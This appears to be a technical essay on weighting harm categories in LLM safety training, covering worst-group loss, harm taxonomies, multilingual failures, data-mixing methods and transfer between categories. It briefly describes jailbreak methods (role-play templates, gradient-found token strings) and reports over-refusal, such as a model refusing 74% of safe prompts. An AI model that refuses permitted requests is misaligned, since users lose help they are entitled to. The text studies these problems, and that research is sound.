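For any fixed model, splitting a group raises the worst-group loss or leaves it unchanged. The worst-group loss stays the same if all the parts have the same loss, or if some other group remains the worst. Because this holds for every model, splitting also can't reduce the lowest worst-group loss that training could reach. Merging groups lowers the worst-group loss or leaves it unchanged, so a developer can improve a reported worst-group score by merging categories. Worst-group scores from a taxonomy with 12 categories aren't comparable with scores from one with 44.

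A merged group also limits how much weight a harm inside it can receive. If the adversary puts all the weight on illegal activity, fraud still gets only a tenth of it, because the proportions inside a group are fixed.

The inequality also holds for excess loss if we use the same reference model before and after the split and don't clip category averages. It can fail when the reference for each category is a specialist model trained on that category. Suppose the model in training has a loss of 0.7 on a category and the specialist has 0.4, so the excess loss is 0.3. If we split the category into two halves, each new specialist is trained on half as many examples and might only reach 0.6. If the model's loss is 0.7 on both halves, the measured excess drops to 0.1 in each, and the category loses priority because its specialists are worse.

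Splitting groups until each example is its own group makes training concentrate on the strangest examples. Oren and colleagues came close to this when they let any set of sentences count as the worst group, and the results were very poor.

### More categories, more starting weight

Splitting a category also changes the starting weights. If ten categories are weighted equally, each has 10% of the weight. If the developer splits one of them into five and again weights all categories equally, there are 14 categories, and the five new ones together start with 5/14 of the weight, or 36%. Each of the other nine drops to 7%. With a uniform mixture, the weights stay at these values throughout training.

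A uniform floor has the same effect. With a uniform fraction of 0.3, splitting the old category into five parts raises the minimum weight on its content from 3% to a combined 10.7%.

The developer can avoid the jump by dividing the old category's weight among its parts, so that each starts at 1/50. The weights then respond more slowly to a part with high loss. If a part's loss is 0.1 higher than that of a category that starts at 1/10, its weight takes about 16 updates to catch up at a step size of 1. With equal starting weights, it would be larger after the first update. The developer also needs to divide the floor among the parts, because otherwise it will gradually restore the extra weight.

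### Source, topic, harm or behaviour

DoReMi groups text by source. This takes little work because a dataset's compilers already know which collection each text came from, but one source can contain very different material. When the smaller proxy model raised the web crawl's weight to 61%, the increase applied to every kind of page in the crawl, whether or not the model was doing badly on that kind.

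Oren and colleagues instead grouped sentences by topic automatically, without metadata. Clustering safety prompts by topic or similarity could separate questions about poisons from questions about bank accounts. It would be less reliable at separating a request to poison someone from a question about treating poisoning, because the two share much of their vocabulary. The number of clusters is also a free choice, and it affects the starting weights as just described.

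A harm taxonomy groups requests by the harm that could result if the model complied. Developers can read the categories, argue about them and match them to a policy, but people or classifiers have to label the data, and the designers have to think of each harm in advance.

The remaining option is to group examples by how the model behaves on them. Panaganti and colleagues grouped mathematics problems by the model's success rate, and some safety methods infer groups from what a model forgets during training. Such groups could capture the fraud prompts in the example even if nobody had thought of fraud as a category. However, the groups change as the model changes, and a group made up only of prompts the model fails on will always look bad. A developer also can't tell from these groups which kind of harm is getting the extra weight.

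### Two harm taxonomies

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset for safety training with about 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs. Its 19 harm categories are endangering national security, insulting behaviour, discriminatory behaviour, endangering public health, copyright issues, violence, drugs, privacy violation, economic crime, mental manipulation, human trafficking, physical harm, sexual content, cybercrime, disrupting public order, environmental damage, psychological harm, white-collar crime and animal abuse.

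The labels apply to a question together with its answer. If a user asks how to make a poison and the model refuses, the pair is labeled safe and has no harm category. This suits a dataset for judging responses, but it is awkward for group-robust training, where the model should learn the refusals and each one needs a group. If the other answer to the same question is harmful, a developer can use its category. If both answers are safe, the developer has to classify the question itself.

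*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models refuse unsafe requests. It sorts the requests into 44 categories of ten prompts each, grouped into four domains.

| Domain | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech generation | 5 | Personal insults, threats, defamation |
| Assistance with crimes or torts | 19 | Self-harm, fraud, malware, terrorism |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 15 | Adult content, fake news, political persuasion |
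| Potentially unqualified advice | 5 | Medical, financial and legal advice |

To build the taxonomy, the researchers first collected the categories of ten earlier test sets and split the broad ones. "Illegal activities", for example, became fraud, animal-related crimes and several others. GPT-4 then assigned the earlier prompts to the new categories. Four of the researchers read every prompt it placed under "Others" and decided whether to add a category or divide an existing one. They repeated the process until all four agreed that no more changes were needed.

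One reason given for avoiding a category called "illegal activities" is that laws differ between countries. Hate speech, for example, can be a crime in Germany but is often protected in the United States, so which prompts fall in the category would depend on whose law the annotators applied.

The next table shows where some harms fall in these two taxonomies and in AILuminate.

| Harm | PKU-SafeRLHF | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
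|---|---|---|---|
| Online fraud | Cybercrime | Fraud, scams and deception | Non-violent crimes |
| Hacking | Cybercrime | System intrusion; malware code | Non-violent crimes |
| Making illegal drugs | Drugs | Illegal crafting, with bombs and guns | Non-violent crimes |
| Forced labour of adults | Human trafficking | Violent crimes | Non-violent crimes |
| Nuclear and biological weapons | No category of their own | Illegal crafting, with drugs | Indiscriminate weapons |
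| Self-harm | No category of its own | Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |

A taxonomy with more categories can still be coarser in places. SORRY-Bench has 44 categories but puts instructions for making methamphetamine in the same one as instructions for making a nuclear weapon. AILuminate has twelve but separates weapons of mass destruction from drug offences. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the closest matches for self-harm are physical harm and psychological harm, so a model that handles suicidal users badly might look acceptable if it refuses most requests about injuring other people.

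The uniform mixture also depends on the taxonomy. SORRY-Bench can be weighted equally by category or by domain, and neither choice is more neutral than the other. Equal weights on its 44 categories give crimes and torts 43% of the weight and self-harm 2.3%. Equal weights on its four domains, and on the categories within each domain, give crimes and torts 25% and self-harm 1.3%.

Whether to include a category can be a matter of policy. Xie, Qi and colleagues tested 56 models and found that they complied with only about 9% to 11% of requests about harassment, sexual crimes and child-related crimes. Most models readily gave legal advice, but Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all such requests. GPT-4o mostly answered requests for advice on adult content, as OpenAI's published guidelines allowed, but the Gemini and Claude models refused nearly all of them. A developer who trained against the worst of the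 44 categories without first removing some would probably teach the model to stop giving legal advice.

### How skewed the data are

Xie, Qi and colleagues used GPT-4's assignments to count how often each category appears in the ten earlier test sets. Fraud, system intrusion, sexual content and social stereotypes appeared often. Self-harm had about a third as many prompts as fraud, and animal-related crimes and the disclosure of personal information were also rare. After the researchers removed duplicates and poor prompts, many categories had too few examples, so they had to write new ones.

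These counts describe test prompts, and developers may train on quite different data. The skew would still matter if someone used the test sets to set group weights during training or to choose between checkpoints. Fraud would then count about three times as much as self-harm in an average over all the prompts.

Ji and colleagues reduced the problem in PKU-SafeRLHF by having language models generate prompts separately for each harm category, starting from 30 hand-picked examples per category. Their earlier dataset, BeaverTails, took its prompts from the internet, and they suspect that this left some categories with very little data. They still list adding data to underrepresented categories as future work.

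Equal numbers of prompts don't guarantee equal variety. A language model that writes 2,000 prompts from 30 examples may produce many near-copies, which the model in training can soon memorise.

### Prompts with several labels

One PKU-SafeRLHF prompt asks how to bribe a government official without leaving evidence. Annotators labeled the harmful answer as privacy violation, economic crime and white-collar crime. Such overlaps are common across the dataset, where the correlation is 0.55 between the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime, and 0.36 between those for privacy violation and cybercrime. Ji and colleagues report a trade-off between making categories finer and keeping them distinct.

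A developer can count the bribery example in all three groups. If those groups have the same size and weight as every other group, the example gets three times the weight of one with a single label. Counting it as a third of an example in each group removes the extra weight. Assigning it only to its main group is simpler, but removes it from the other two, which may change their measured losses.

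The rule that splitting a category can't lower the worst-group loss also fails when the new groups overlap. Suppose a category has three prompts: one about theft, one about fraud and one about both. The model fails on the first two and handles the third safely, so the category's unsafe-response rate is 67%. If the developer splits the category into theft and fraud and counts the third prompt in both, each group's rate is only 50%, because the one safe response is counted twice.

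Annotation rules can also remove labels. PKU-SafeRLHF grades harmful answers by severity, and annotators may leave out a category if its harm is much less severe than the others. In one example from the guidelines, an answer causes serious violence and physical harm but only minor psychological harm and economic crime, and annotators should mark only violence and physical harm. This keeps the labels short, but a group-robust method would have less data on psychological harm than the responses contain.

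### Tiny categories

Finer categories expose more failures but have fewer examples each, which makes the worst category harder to identify. In the earlier example of twelve equally safe categories with ten test prompts each, all had a true failure rate of 10%, but there was a 58% chance that at least one would measure 30% or more from noise alone. With SORRY-Bench's 44 categories, also with ten prompts each, the chance is 96%.

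One compromise is to pull each small category's rate towards that of its broader category. Suppose fraud has three unsafe responses in ten prompts and the broader category's rate is 5%. Adding 20 imaginary prompts at the 5% rate, one of them with an unsafe response, gives an estimate of 4 in 30, or 13%. Fraud would still stand out, but less, and the correction would shrink as the developer collected real prompts. The drawback is that the reweighting would adjust more slowly when a small category really is bad.

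Even with accurate rates, more weight can't supply the variety that a category with ten training examples lacks.

### Labels that vary between annotators and languages

When annotators mislabel a modest share of a large category, those prompts can make up much of a small one. In the earlier example of 900 theft prompts and 100 fraud prompts, suppose annotators wrongly file 10% of the theft prompts under fraud. The fraud category now has 190 prompts, nearly half of them about theft, and its unsafe-response rate falls from 30% to about 17%. The theft category's rate doesn't change. Errors of this kind usually make small categories look more like large ones.

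Errors on this scale are realistic. Ji and colleagues found that human annotators disagreed noticeably even after extensive training, so they had GPT-4 propose labels for people to revise. A batch passes the human quality check if at least 85% of the sampled labels are right. A model they trained to predict the harm categories got every label right for 71.3% of pairs, and they attribute its errors partly to overlapping categories. Starting from GPT-4's suggestions should make the annotators more consistent, but it may also make them repeat GPT-4's mistakes.

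A model's failure in one language can go unseen within a correctly labelled category. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a multilingual dataset for *How I Aligned Your Model* by replacing the harmful words in English prompts with placeholders, translating the rest, and then filling the gaps in the target language. In some versions they used local organisations, events or slang, because a direct translation of an English prompt keeps its English references.

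Olmo 3.1 32B gave no unsafe responses to 200 English seed prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Its average unsafe response rate was 13.7% on translated versions in 60 languages and 11.9% on versions with local references. Llama 3.3 70B had a lower rate on the translations (5.3%) than on the English prompts (13.0%). The translated prompts also vary the wording and the items they mention, so language may not explain the whole difference. If a tenth of a category's prompts were translations and the rest were English, a model with Olmo's rates would score 1.4% on the category, and there would be little reason to give the category more weight in training.

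Xie, Qi and colleagues saw a larger jump in an older model, Gemma 7B. It complied with 18% of their English prompts, and that rate rose by 55 to 60 percentage points when they translated the prompts into Malayalam, Tamil or Marathi. Mistral 7B complied much less often in those languages, apparently because it handled them poorly. A low unsafe-response rate in a rare language may therefore mean only that the model can't yet answer, and the rate could rise as the model gets better at the language.

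Making every combination of category and language a separate group would expose these failures, but 19 categories and 60 languages would produce 1,140 groups, most of them tiny. Pairing broad harm categories with a few sets of languages would be more practical.

Labels can also become less certain outside English. Neuwinger and colleagues asked native or fluent speakers to check samples in eleven languages. The speakers agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Some of the prompts labeled harmless could be harmful in a particular context. A developer who included harmless prompts as a group, to stop the model from refusing everything, would be training it to answer some requests that local speakers think it should refuse.

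### Harms without a category

If a harm has no category of its own, the adversary can't raise its weight separately. Its prompts may fall inside another category, as fraud did in the first example, and share whatever weight that category receives. If the developer drops prompts that don't fit the taxonomy, they get no weight at all. If the dataset has no prompts about the harm, no choice of weights can train the model on it directly, although training on other harms may still carry over.

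Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their 19 categories may not cover every harm, and they say that legal, medical and financial uses need more specialised labels. A category for leftovers can help if someone reads its contents. The review of "Others" in SORRY-Bench worked this way, but it could find only harms already in one of the ten earlier test sets. Keeping the leftovers as a permanent group is less useful, because the group's average is a poor measure of any one harm in it.

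### Adult content in two safety-training methods

Several studies have found that safety training protects against some categories of harm much better than others. The most detailed results come from Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*. They tested models that had been trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model using two methods, Safe RLHF and SACPO. Safe RLHF uses reinforcement learning with separate measures of helpfulness and safety. SACPO applies DPO twice, first to pairs ranked by helpfulness and then to pairs ranked by safety.

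The test had 68 prompts from each of 66 narrow categories, and the results combine these into 16 broader ones. The table gives the share of responses that MD-Judge, a safety classifier, labelled unsafe.

| Category | Before preference training (%) | Safe RLHF, first version (%) | Safe RLHF, third version (%) | SACPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 70.1 | 46.1 | 37.7 | 44.1 |
| Security threats | 70.6 | 20.9 | 4.1 | 11.8 |
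| Privacy infringement | 77.2 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| Illegal activities | 72.6 | 9.9 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| Misconceptions and false beliefs | 36.3 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A reader can't tell from SACPO's average failure rate of about 8.5% over the 16 categories that the model fails on 44% of adult-content prompts. The gap is too large to be sampling noise. It also wasn't visible in advance, because the model started out slightly worse on privacy than on adult content.

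The size of the gap depends on which classifier judges the responses. Llama Guard 3, another classifier, labelled 21.1% of SACPO's adult-content responses unsafe, compared with 7.4% of those from the third version of Safe RLHF. Adult content was still the worst category for every safety-trained model under both classifiers.

Tran and colleagues looked for an explanation of the adult-content gap in the training data, which came from PKU-SafeRLHF. Adult content had about as many examples as other categories, and the share of its pairs in which MD-Judge rated the preferred response as safer was not unusually low. They then removed the 577 pairs, out of 26,872, in which the preferred response looked clearly less safe than the other. At the same settings, this made the model safer but generally less helpful, so the trade-off between safety and helpfulness was about the same. They suggest that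 some categories may be harder to align than others and that categories may influence each other, but they did not test either idea. They also did not add adult-content data to see whether the gap would close.

A mismatch between category definitions could be part of the answer. PKU-SafeRLHF defines its sexual-content category mainly through illegal pornography and acts without consent. One of the test prompts asks the model how it feels about being tied up and dominated, and SACPO's model replied that it enjoys this in a safe and consensual setting. Annotators using the PKU-SafeRLHF definition might well accept that reply, but it counts as a failure under the test's taxonomy. If so, giving the sexual-content category more weight would do little to change such replies. However, the pairs in the experiment may have been labelled under other definitions.

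Stronger safety training reduced the gap, but it also made the model refuse harmless requests. Tran and colleagues found that the model had become more likely to begin with words such as "sorry" even after strings of random tokens. They measured this tendency and subtracted it during generation. The resulting model gave unsafe responses to 23.5% of adult-content prompts and was almost as helpful as SACPO's. Adult content was still its worst category by a wide margin.

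### Uneven gains from safety reinforcement learning

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs to get harmful answers. They used the 200 HarmBench prompts in six categories to compare Qwen3-4B with a version given extra reinforcement learning for safety. JailBroken, the attack that needed the least computation, wraps each prompt in a randomly chosen template, such as a role-play or an encoded message, and tries again up to ten times.

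Overall, the extra safety training raised the computation an attacker needed to succeed on half of the prompts from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations per prompt. But in the safety-trained model, the same success rate took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. For cybercrime and illegal activities, the attacker gained more per unit of computation than against the original model. The paper's text also lists chemical and biological weapons among the categories that got worse. A figure caption lists misinformation instead, but the text puts misinformation among the largest improvements.

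Ehghaghi and colleagues say the differences probably reflect imbalances in the safety training data, but they didn't examine the model's training data or vary the mixture. As evidence, they cite SORRY-Bench for a threefold skew in safety fine-tuning datasets, but its count covers test sets. The count also doesn't fit their explanation. System intrusion was one of its most common categories, so if the training data had the same skew, cybercrime should have been among the better protected categories. Sexual content was also common in the count, yet it was the worst category in the SACPO experiment.

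Harm categories can also hide differences between attacks. The safety-trained model did worse overall against an attack that uses the model's gradients to find a disruptive string of tokens, with the attack's success rate rising from 36% to 67%. A developer who grouped the training prompts only by harm would not have seen this increase in any group.

### Best-to-worst gaps across 121 models

The broadest survey is *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), which ran 46 English-language tests on 121 models and divided the results into 215 categories. For each model and test, Deniz and colleagues subtracted the worst category's score from the best one's, then averaged the differences. The average gap was 16.8 points in tests of whether models handle harmful requests safely, 41.1 in tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, and 47.0 in tests of whether they resist jailbreaks.

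Categories in *aiXamine* can be topics, programming languages or types of attack. The figure of 47.0 is a gap between types of jailbreak attack rather than between harms, and Deniz and colleagues interpret it as showing that resistance to one style of attack does little to predict resistance to another. The 16.8-point gap is closer to a difference in protection between harm categories.

Even that figure overstates the real differences by an unknown amount, because the gap between the best and worst of several noisy scores is never negative. If a model had a true score of 90% in each of ten categories, with 50 prompts per category, the expected gap would be about 13 points. More categories or fewer prompts would make it larger. Deniz and colleagues also report individual cases that are harder to attribute to noise, such as Grok 3, which scored above 90 in two categories of one safety test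 and below 70 in three others.

They explain the gaps as a form of overfitting, in which models learn to refuse the kinds of request in their training data and don't generalise to others. This is plausible, but they didn't test it and had no access to the training data of most of the models. To tell whether a gap comes from a shortage of data or from a category being harder to learn, someone would have to train the same model several times, changing only the amount of data in that category.

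## How training on one group changes the others

Changing the amount of data in one category changes how well the model does on the others. A model that learns to refuse requests for phishing emails may get better at refusing other kinds of fraud, or it may start refusing harmless questions about email. DoReMi's large model got better at predicting ArXiv papers despite training on far fewer of them, so a group can improve mainly through training on other data. Adding data from the worst group may therefore not be the best way to improve the model's performance on it.

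### The interaction matrix

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aioli*, describe these effects with a matrix. They divide training into short rounds and model the loss on group $i$ after a round as

$$L_i^{t+1}=L_i^t-\sum_{j=1}^m A_{ij}\,p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is group $j$'s share of the data in that round. The entry $A_{ij}$ is how much the loss on group $i$ would fall if the whole round went to group $j$. Entries on the diagonal give each group's effect on itself. A negative entry means that training on group $j$ makes the model worse on group $i$.

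Chen and colleagues measured one such matrix using a small model. They trained it for 2,000 steps on equal parts of GitHub code and C4, a collection of web text, and then tried different mixtures for the next 100 steps.

| | Training on GitHub | Training on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in GitHub loss | 0.148 | 0.011 |
| Fall in C4 loss | −0.013 | 0.087 |

Training mostly on code slightly raised the loss on web text. Over 100 steps, the loss on C4 rose by 0.003 when 90% of the data came from GitHub, whereas it fell by 0.037 with an equal mixture.

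If the aim is the lowest average loss, the value of training on a group is the sum of its column, here 0.135 for GitHub and 0.098 for C4. The exponentiated gradient update then becomes

$$p_j\leftarrow\frac{p_j\exp\!\big(\eta\sum_i A_{ij}\big)}{\sum_k p_k\exp\!\big(\eta\sum_i A_{ik}\big)}.$$

If every entry off the diagonal is zero and each diagonal entry is that group's excess loss, clipped at zero, then the column sums are the clipped excess losses and the rule is DoReMi's update. Chen and colleagues prove this for the training of DoReMi's proxy model. Viewed as a way to lower average loss, DoReMi assumes that training on a group helps only that group, and that the groups with the highest excess loss improve fastest.

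The equivalence applies to the update, not to DoReMi's objective. The worst-group game doesn't need a diagonal matrix, because the adversary's weights only set how much each group's loss matters, and the model's gradient steps already include any effects between groups. But DoReMi then uses the same weights to decide how much data to draw from each group for the large model, and the group whose loss matters most isn't always the best source of data for lowering that loss.

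### When another group's data help more

Suppose harm category B has only 20 near-identical examples, while a related category A has thousands of varied ones. The model's loss on held-out prompts is 0.8 on A and 1.2 on B. One round of training has these effects:

| | Training on A | Training on B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in A's loss | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Fall in B's loss | 0.08 | 0.04 |

If the effects stay constant, three fixed mixtures give the following losses after five rounds.

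| Share of training on B | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Training only on A is best for both categories. A worst-group rule instead shifts weight toward B, because B has the higher loss in every round. Starting from equal weights with a step size of 1, it gives B 87% of the weight after five updates. Using excess loss doesn't help if B's excess is also larger.

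A rule could instead keep the adversary's weights $q_i$ for deciding which losses matter, and choose the data by their measured effect on those losses:

$$p_j\leftarrow\frac{p_j\exp\!\big(\eta\sum_i q_iA_{ij}\big)}{\sum_k p_k\exp\!\big(\eta\sum_i q_iA_{ik}\big)}.$$

With all of $q$ on B, the sums are 0.08 for A and 0.04 for B, so the share of A would grow.

Chen and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea, using one target group. They trained on ArXiv, books and GitHub and measured perplexity on StackExchange, a collection of questions and answers that they left out of training. A uniform mixture gave a perplexity of 39.6. Choosing the mixture by its effect on StackExchange lowered this by 4.0 to 7.6 points, depending on the method. The experiment shows that other groups' data can differ greatly in how much they help a target, but not that they can help more than the target's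 own data would.

In pretraining, a group's own data usually seem to help it most. In the GitHub and C4 matrix, the diagonal entry is by far the largest in each row. For ArXiv and StackExchange, each group's own data lowered its loss at least four times as much as the other group's data did. The *Aioli* experiments include an exception, a mixture of books and C4. Past a certain share of books, adding more raised the loss on books, so the model needed some web text to predict books well. Such exceptions seem more likely in a small, repetitive harm category than in a large text collection, because the model soon memorises the category's examples.

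The case for favouring the worst group can be stronger when training on another group raises its loss. Suppose self-harm is the worst group, and its example answers are supportive replies, while those on fraud are flat refusals. A round of training on fraud lowers the fraud loss by 0.10 but raises the self-harm loss by 0.05, because the model starts giving flat refusals there too. A round on self-harm lowers its own loss by 0.05 and leaves the fraud loss unchanged. With equal shares, the self-harm loss does not change on average. With 80% self-harm, it falls by an average of 0.03 per round, and the fraud loss still falls by 0.02. The extra weight lowers the self-harm loss both by adding self-harm examples and by removing some of the fraud examples that raise it.

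### Three ways to fill in the matrix

DoGE, another method for choosing pretraining mixtures, estimates the effects from gradients. A small gradient step on group $j$ lowers the loss on group $i$ by about the learning rate times the inner product of the two groups' gradients:

$$A_{ij}=\big\langle\nabla L_i,\nabla L_j\big\rangle.$$

Training on one group helps another when their gradients point in similar directions and harms it when they point in opposite directions. However, the formula describes a single small step, and gradients from individual batches are noisy. DoGE needs one extra training run, using a proxy model, to find the average domain weights.

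Skill-It measures these effects directly by training a separate model on each group and recording the relative fall in loss on every group. During the main run, it multiplies these figures by the current losses, so data that help high-loss groups gain weight. This makes it closer than DoReMi or DoGE to a worst-group method that accounts for interactions between groups. Its weakness is that it keeps the measured effects fixed, although the real effects can change during training. In the GitHub and C4 experiment, the column sums favoured GitHub after 2,000 steps but were almost equal after 4,000, at 0.016 and 0.017.

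Aioli estimates the matrix during the main run. It splits training into 20 rounds and uses the first part of each for measurement. In that part, the model trains briefly on a series of test mixtures, each three quarters uniform and one quarter a single group. Aioli records how every group's loss changes, solves a set of linear equations to get the matrix, and uses it to set the mixture for the rest of the round. This requires no extra training runs, but Aioli has to measure validation losses many times.

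### The comparison with a uniform mixture

Chen and colleagues compared these methods by training models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources from SlimPajama. Three combinations had two sources, two had three, and one had all seven. They also tested data mixing laws, a method that fits a formula to the results of separate runs, and a grid search over ten mixtures. The table gives the change in average test perplexity relative to a uniform mixture, so negative numbers are improvements.

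| Method | Extra training runs | Better than uniform | Mean change | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 10 | 4 of 6 | −0.15 | +0.49 |
| Data mixing laws | 10 | 4 of 6 | +0.05 | +1.64 |
| Skill-It | one per source | 5 of 6 | −0.24 | +0.55 |
| DoReMi | 2 | 3 of 6 | +2.00 | +6.90 |
| DoGE | 1 | 1 of 6 | +0.55 | +1.84 |
| Aioli | 0 | 6 of 6 | −0.27 | −0.20 |

Aioli beat the uniform mixture on every combination, which no earlier method did. But it lowered perplexity by only about 0.8% on average relative to the uniform mixture, and Skill-It lowered it by nearly as much. Skill-It failed to beat the uniform mixture only on GitHub and C4, the pair whose best mixture changed during training.

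DoReMi failed only on the three combinations that included GitHub. In one run of each, it gave GitHub an average weight of 86%, 71% and 47%. DoReMi's early bias towards predictable text such as code may have mattered more here than in its original experiment, because the runs with two or three sources lasted only 5,000 steps, or about 82 million tokens. By the matrix above, the C4 loss would fall by about 0.001 over 100 steps at 86% GitHub, compared with 0.037 under an equal mixture.

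One defence of DoReMi is that it minimises worst-group excess loss, not average perplexity. Average perplexity is also more sensitive to changes in loss on text that is hard to predict. Suppose the loss is 1.5 on code and 4.0 on web text, which correspond to perplexities of 4.5 and 54.6. Lowering the code loss by 0.1 and raising the web loss by 0.1 leaves the average loss unchanged but raises the average perplexity by 2.7.

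The defence fails for the three combinations where DoReMi lost. The reference model in this comparison was itself trained on a uniform mixture, so a model trained on that mixture has an excess loss of about zero on every group. If DoReMi's model has a higher average perplexity, it must be worse than the reference on at least one group. Its worst-group excess loss, the measure DoReMi is meant to minimise, is then higher than the uniform mixture's. On GitHub and C4, average perplexity rose by 5.3 points, so perplexity on at least one of the two groups rose by at least that much.

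For the three combinations where DoReMi won, the averages don't show whether the worst group improved. The comparison is also stronger evidence against this use of DoReMi than against worst-group training in general, because the models were small, the runs were short, and the step size was 0.01, whereas Xie and colleagues used 1.

Interactions between groups account for little of Aioli's advantage. A version that kept only the diagonal of the matrix beat the uniform mixture on all six combinations, by an average of 0.23 points, compared with 0.27 for the full method. Both versions measure how fast each group improves when the model trains on it. DoReMi's excess loss measures how far the model is from the reference, which can be a poor predictor of how quickly more data would help. The values on DoReMi's diagonal therefore seem to have hurt its performance more than the missing off-diagonal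 entries did.

Lower perplexity also didn't lead to better scores on question-answering tests. On all seven sources, average accuracy was 30.5% with the uniform mixture, 31.1% with Aioli and 32.4% with DoReMi. Much of that gap came from one test of yes-or-no questions, where the uniform mixture scored 39.4%, below random guessing. Without that test, the three averages lie between 29.1% and 29.8%, too close to rank the methods.

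### Regression on many small runs

Other methods learn how groups interact by comparing complete training runs:

1. Choose many different mixtures.
2. Train a small model on each mixture and record its losses or test scores.
3. Fit a formula that predicts the results from the mixture weights.
4. Find the mixture with the best predicted result and train the large model on it.

The formula in data mixing laws comes from Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*. It predicts the loss on group $i$ as

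$$L_i(p)=c_i+k_i\exp\!\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m t_{ij}\,p_j\Big),$$

where $c_i$ is the loss that no mixture can remove and $t_{ij}$ describes the effect of group $j$ on group $i$. Ye and colleagues trained models on 32 mixtures of code, books and web text, fitted the formula to 24 of them and predicted the other eight. The average error on code was about 0.04, compared with 0.88 for a guess halfway between the highest and lowest losses. They also combined the formula with predictions for larger models and longer runs. The resulting mixture let a 1-billion-parameter model match one that had trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture.

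In the fitted effects among five broad kinds of text from The Pile, performance on each kind depended mostly on training data of that kind, which supports the common practice of adding data where a model is weak. Training on dialogue also helped with internet text, while training on code and mathematics problems seemed to make performance on prose worse.

Only the differences between effects $t_{ij}$ in the same row are meaningful, not their signs. Because the mixture weights sum to one, adding the same number $a$ to every $t_{ij}$ in a row multiplies the exponential by $e^a$, and dividing $k_i$ by $e^a$ cancels the change. The predictions stay the same, but an effect that looked harmful can look helpful. The fit can therefore show that mathematics helps prose less than other text does, but not that mathematics harms prose.

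A group's value can also depend on which other groups are in the training data. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, reanalysed 512 small training runs from RegMix, a regression method, on mixtures of 17 domains from The Pile. They added a term for each pair of domains, proportional to the product of their shares. Several domains that looked weak on their own became useful in combination with others, especially web text. Skill-It trains on a single domain to measure its effects, which could miss such combinations.

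### What mixing methods optimised in 2026

Recent regression methods differ mainly in how they choose and run the small experiments. RegMix and Olmix sample random mixtures, usually near the natural proportions of the data. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, found that such mixtures can be too similar to show what each domain contributes. Their mixtures instead give each domain either its maximum permitted share or nothing, except for at most one domain that takes the remainder. They then fit a linear formula to the results. With 288 domains, this raised benchmark accuracy by a relative 11% on average over the best nonlinear alternative.

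*Always Learning, Always Mixing* (Hu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) introduces OP-Mix. For each domain, OP-Mix trains a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter, on top of the current model instead of training separate small models. Averaging the adapters in different proportions simulates different mixtures without more training. For models of 150 to 530 million parameters, perplexity was 6.3% better than with sampling in proportion to domain size, and 5% to 6% better than with Olmix.

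None of these methods protects the worst group by default. LinMix optimises chosen benchmarks or the loss on a validation set, and OP-Mix minimises a sum of task losses with weights that the user sets. When Baniecki and colleagues optimised for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, their linear method gave four of 24 web topics as much data as their limits allowed: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. A domain that doesn't help the target can get no data, even if the model's loss on it is high.

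A developer could use the same regressions to minimize the worst group's loss. Ye and colleagues' formula predicts each group's loss separately, so step 4 could choose the mixture whose highest predicted group loss is lowest. When every $k_i$ is positive, each predicted loss is convex in the mixture weights, and so is their maximum, which makes the search easy. The chosen mixture would account for effects between groups, but errors in the fitted formulas could still make the wrong group look worst.

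The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of data mixing as the lowest loss on a held-out set. It reports that uniform and proportional sampling remain strong baselines. It also warns that a good mixture may not carry over to other domains, models or validation sets, and that the lack of standard tests makes methods hard to compare.

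Safety data can also get a fixed share of training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of reinforcement-learning tasks that covers harmless requests and every harm category in the developer's policy. In one stage of training, the set as a whole makes up a fixed 5% of the mixture.

### Transfer between harm categories

There is little direct evidence of how training on one harm category affects another. The clearest experiment is in *Safety for Whom?* by López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political propaganda and targeted persuasion, using no harmful prompts on other topics. They then tested it on three broad sets of harmful requests and on XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts contain wording that looks dangerous.

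| Measure | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful political prompts refused | 9.47 | 84.75 |
| Unsafe responses on the three broad tests | 26.26 | 0.14 |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 2.00 | 74.00 |

Training on one category almost eliminated unsafe responses on the broad tests, but the model also refused 185 of the 250 safe prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues say they can't separate the improvement in safety from this rise in refusals. An interaction matrix with only harm categories would show helpful effects everywhere, but adding harmless prompts as a group would show the rise in refusals of safe prompts.

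In a separate comparison, replacing another source's answers to harmless prompts with the model's own verified answers cut refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%. López-Ávila and colleagues describe the resulting increase in unsafe responses as modest, so some of the transfer may persist without blanket refusal. They also cite ThinkSafe, a similar method applied to the same model with training data covering many kinds of harm. The resulting model's unsafe-response rate averaged 5.6% on the three broad tests, and it refused only 1.2% of safe prompts. The training settings differed, but covering more harms seems a better way to achieve broad safety than relying on transfer from one.

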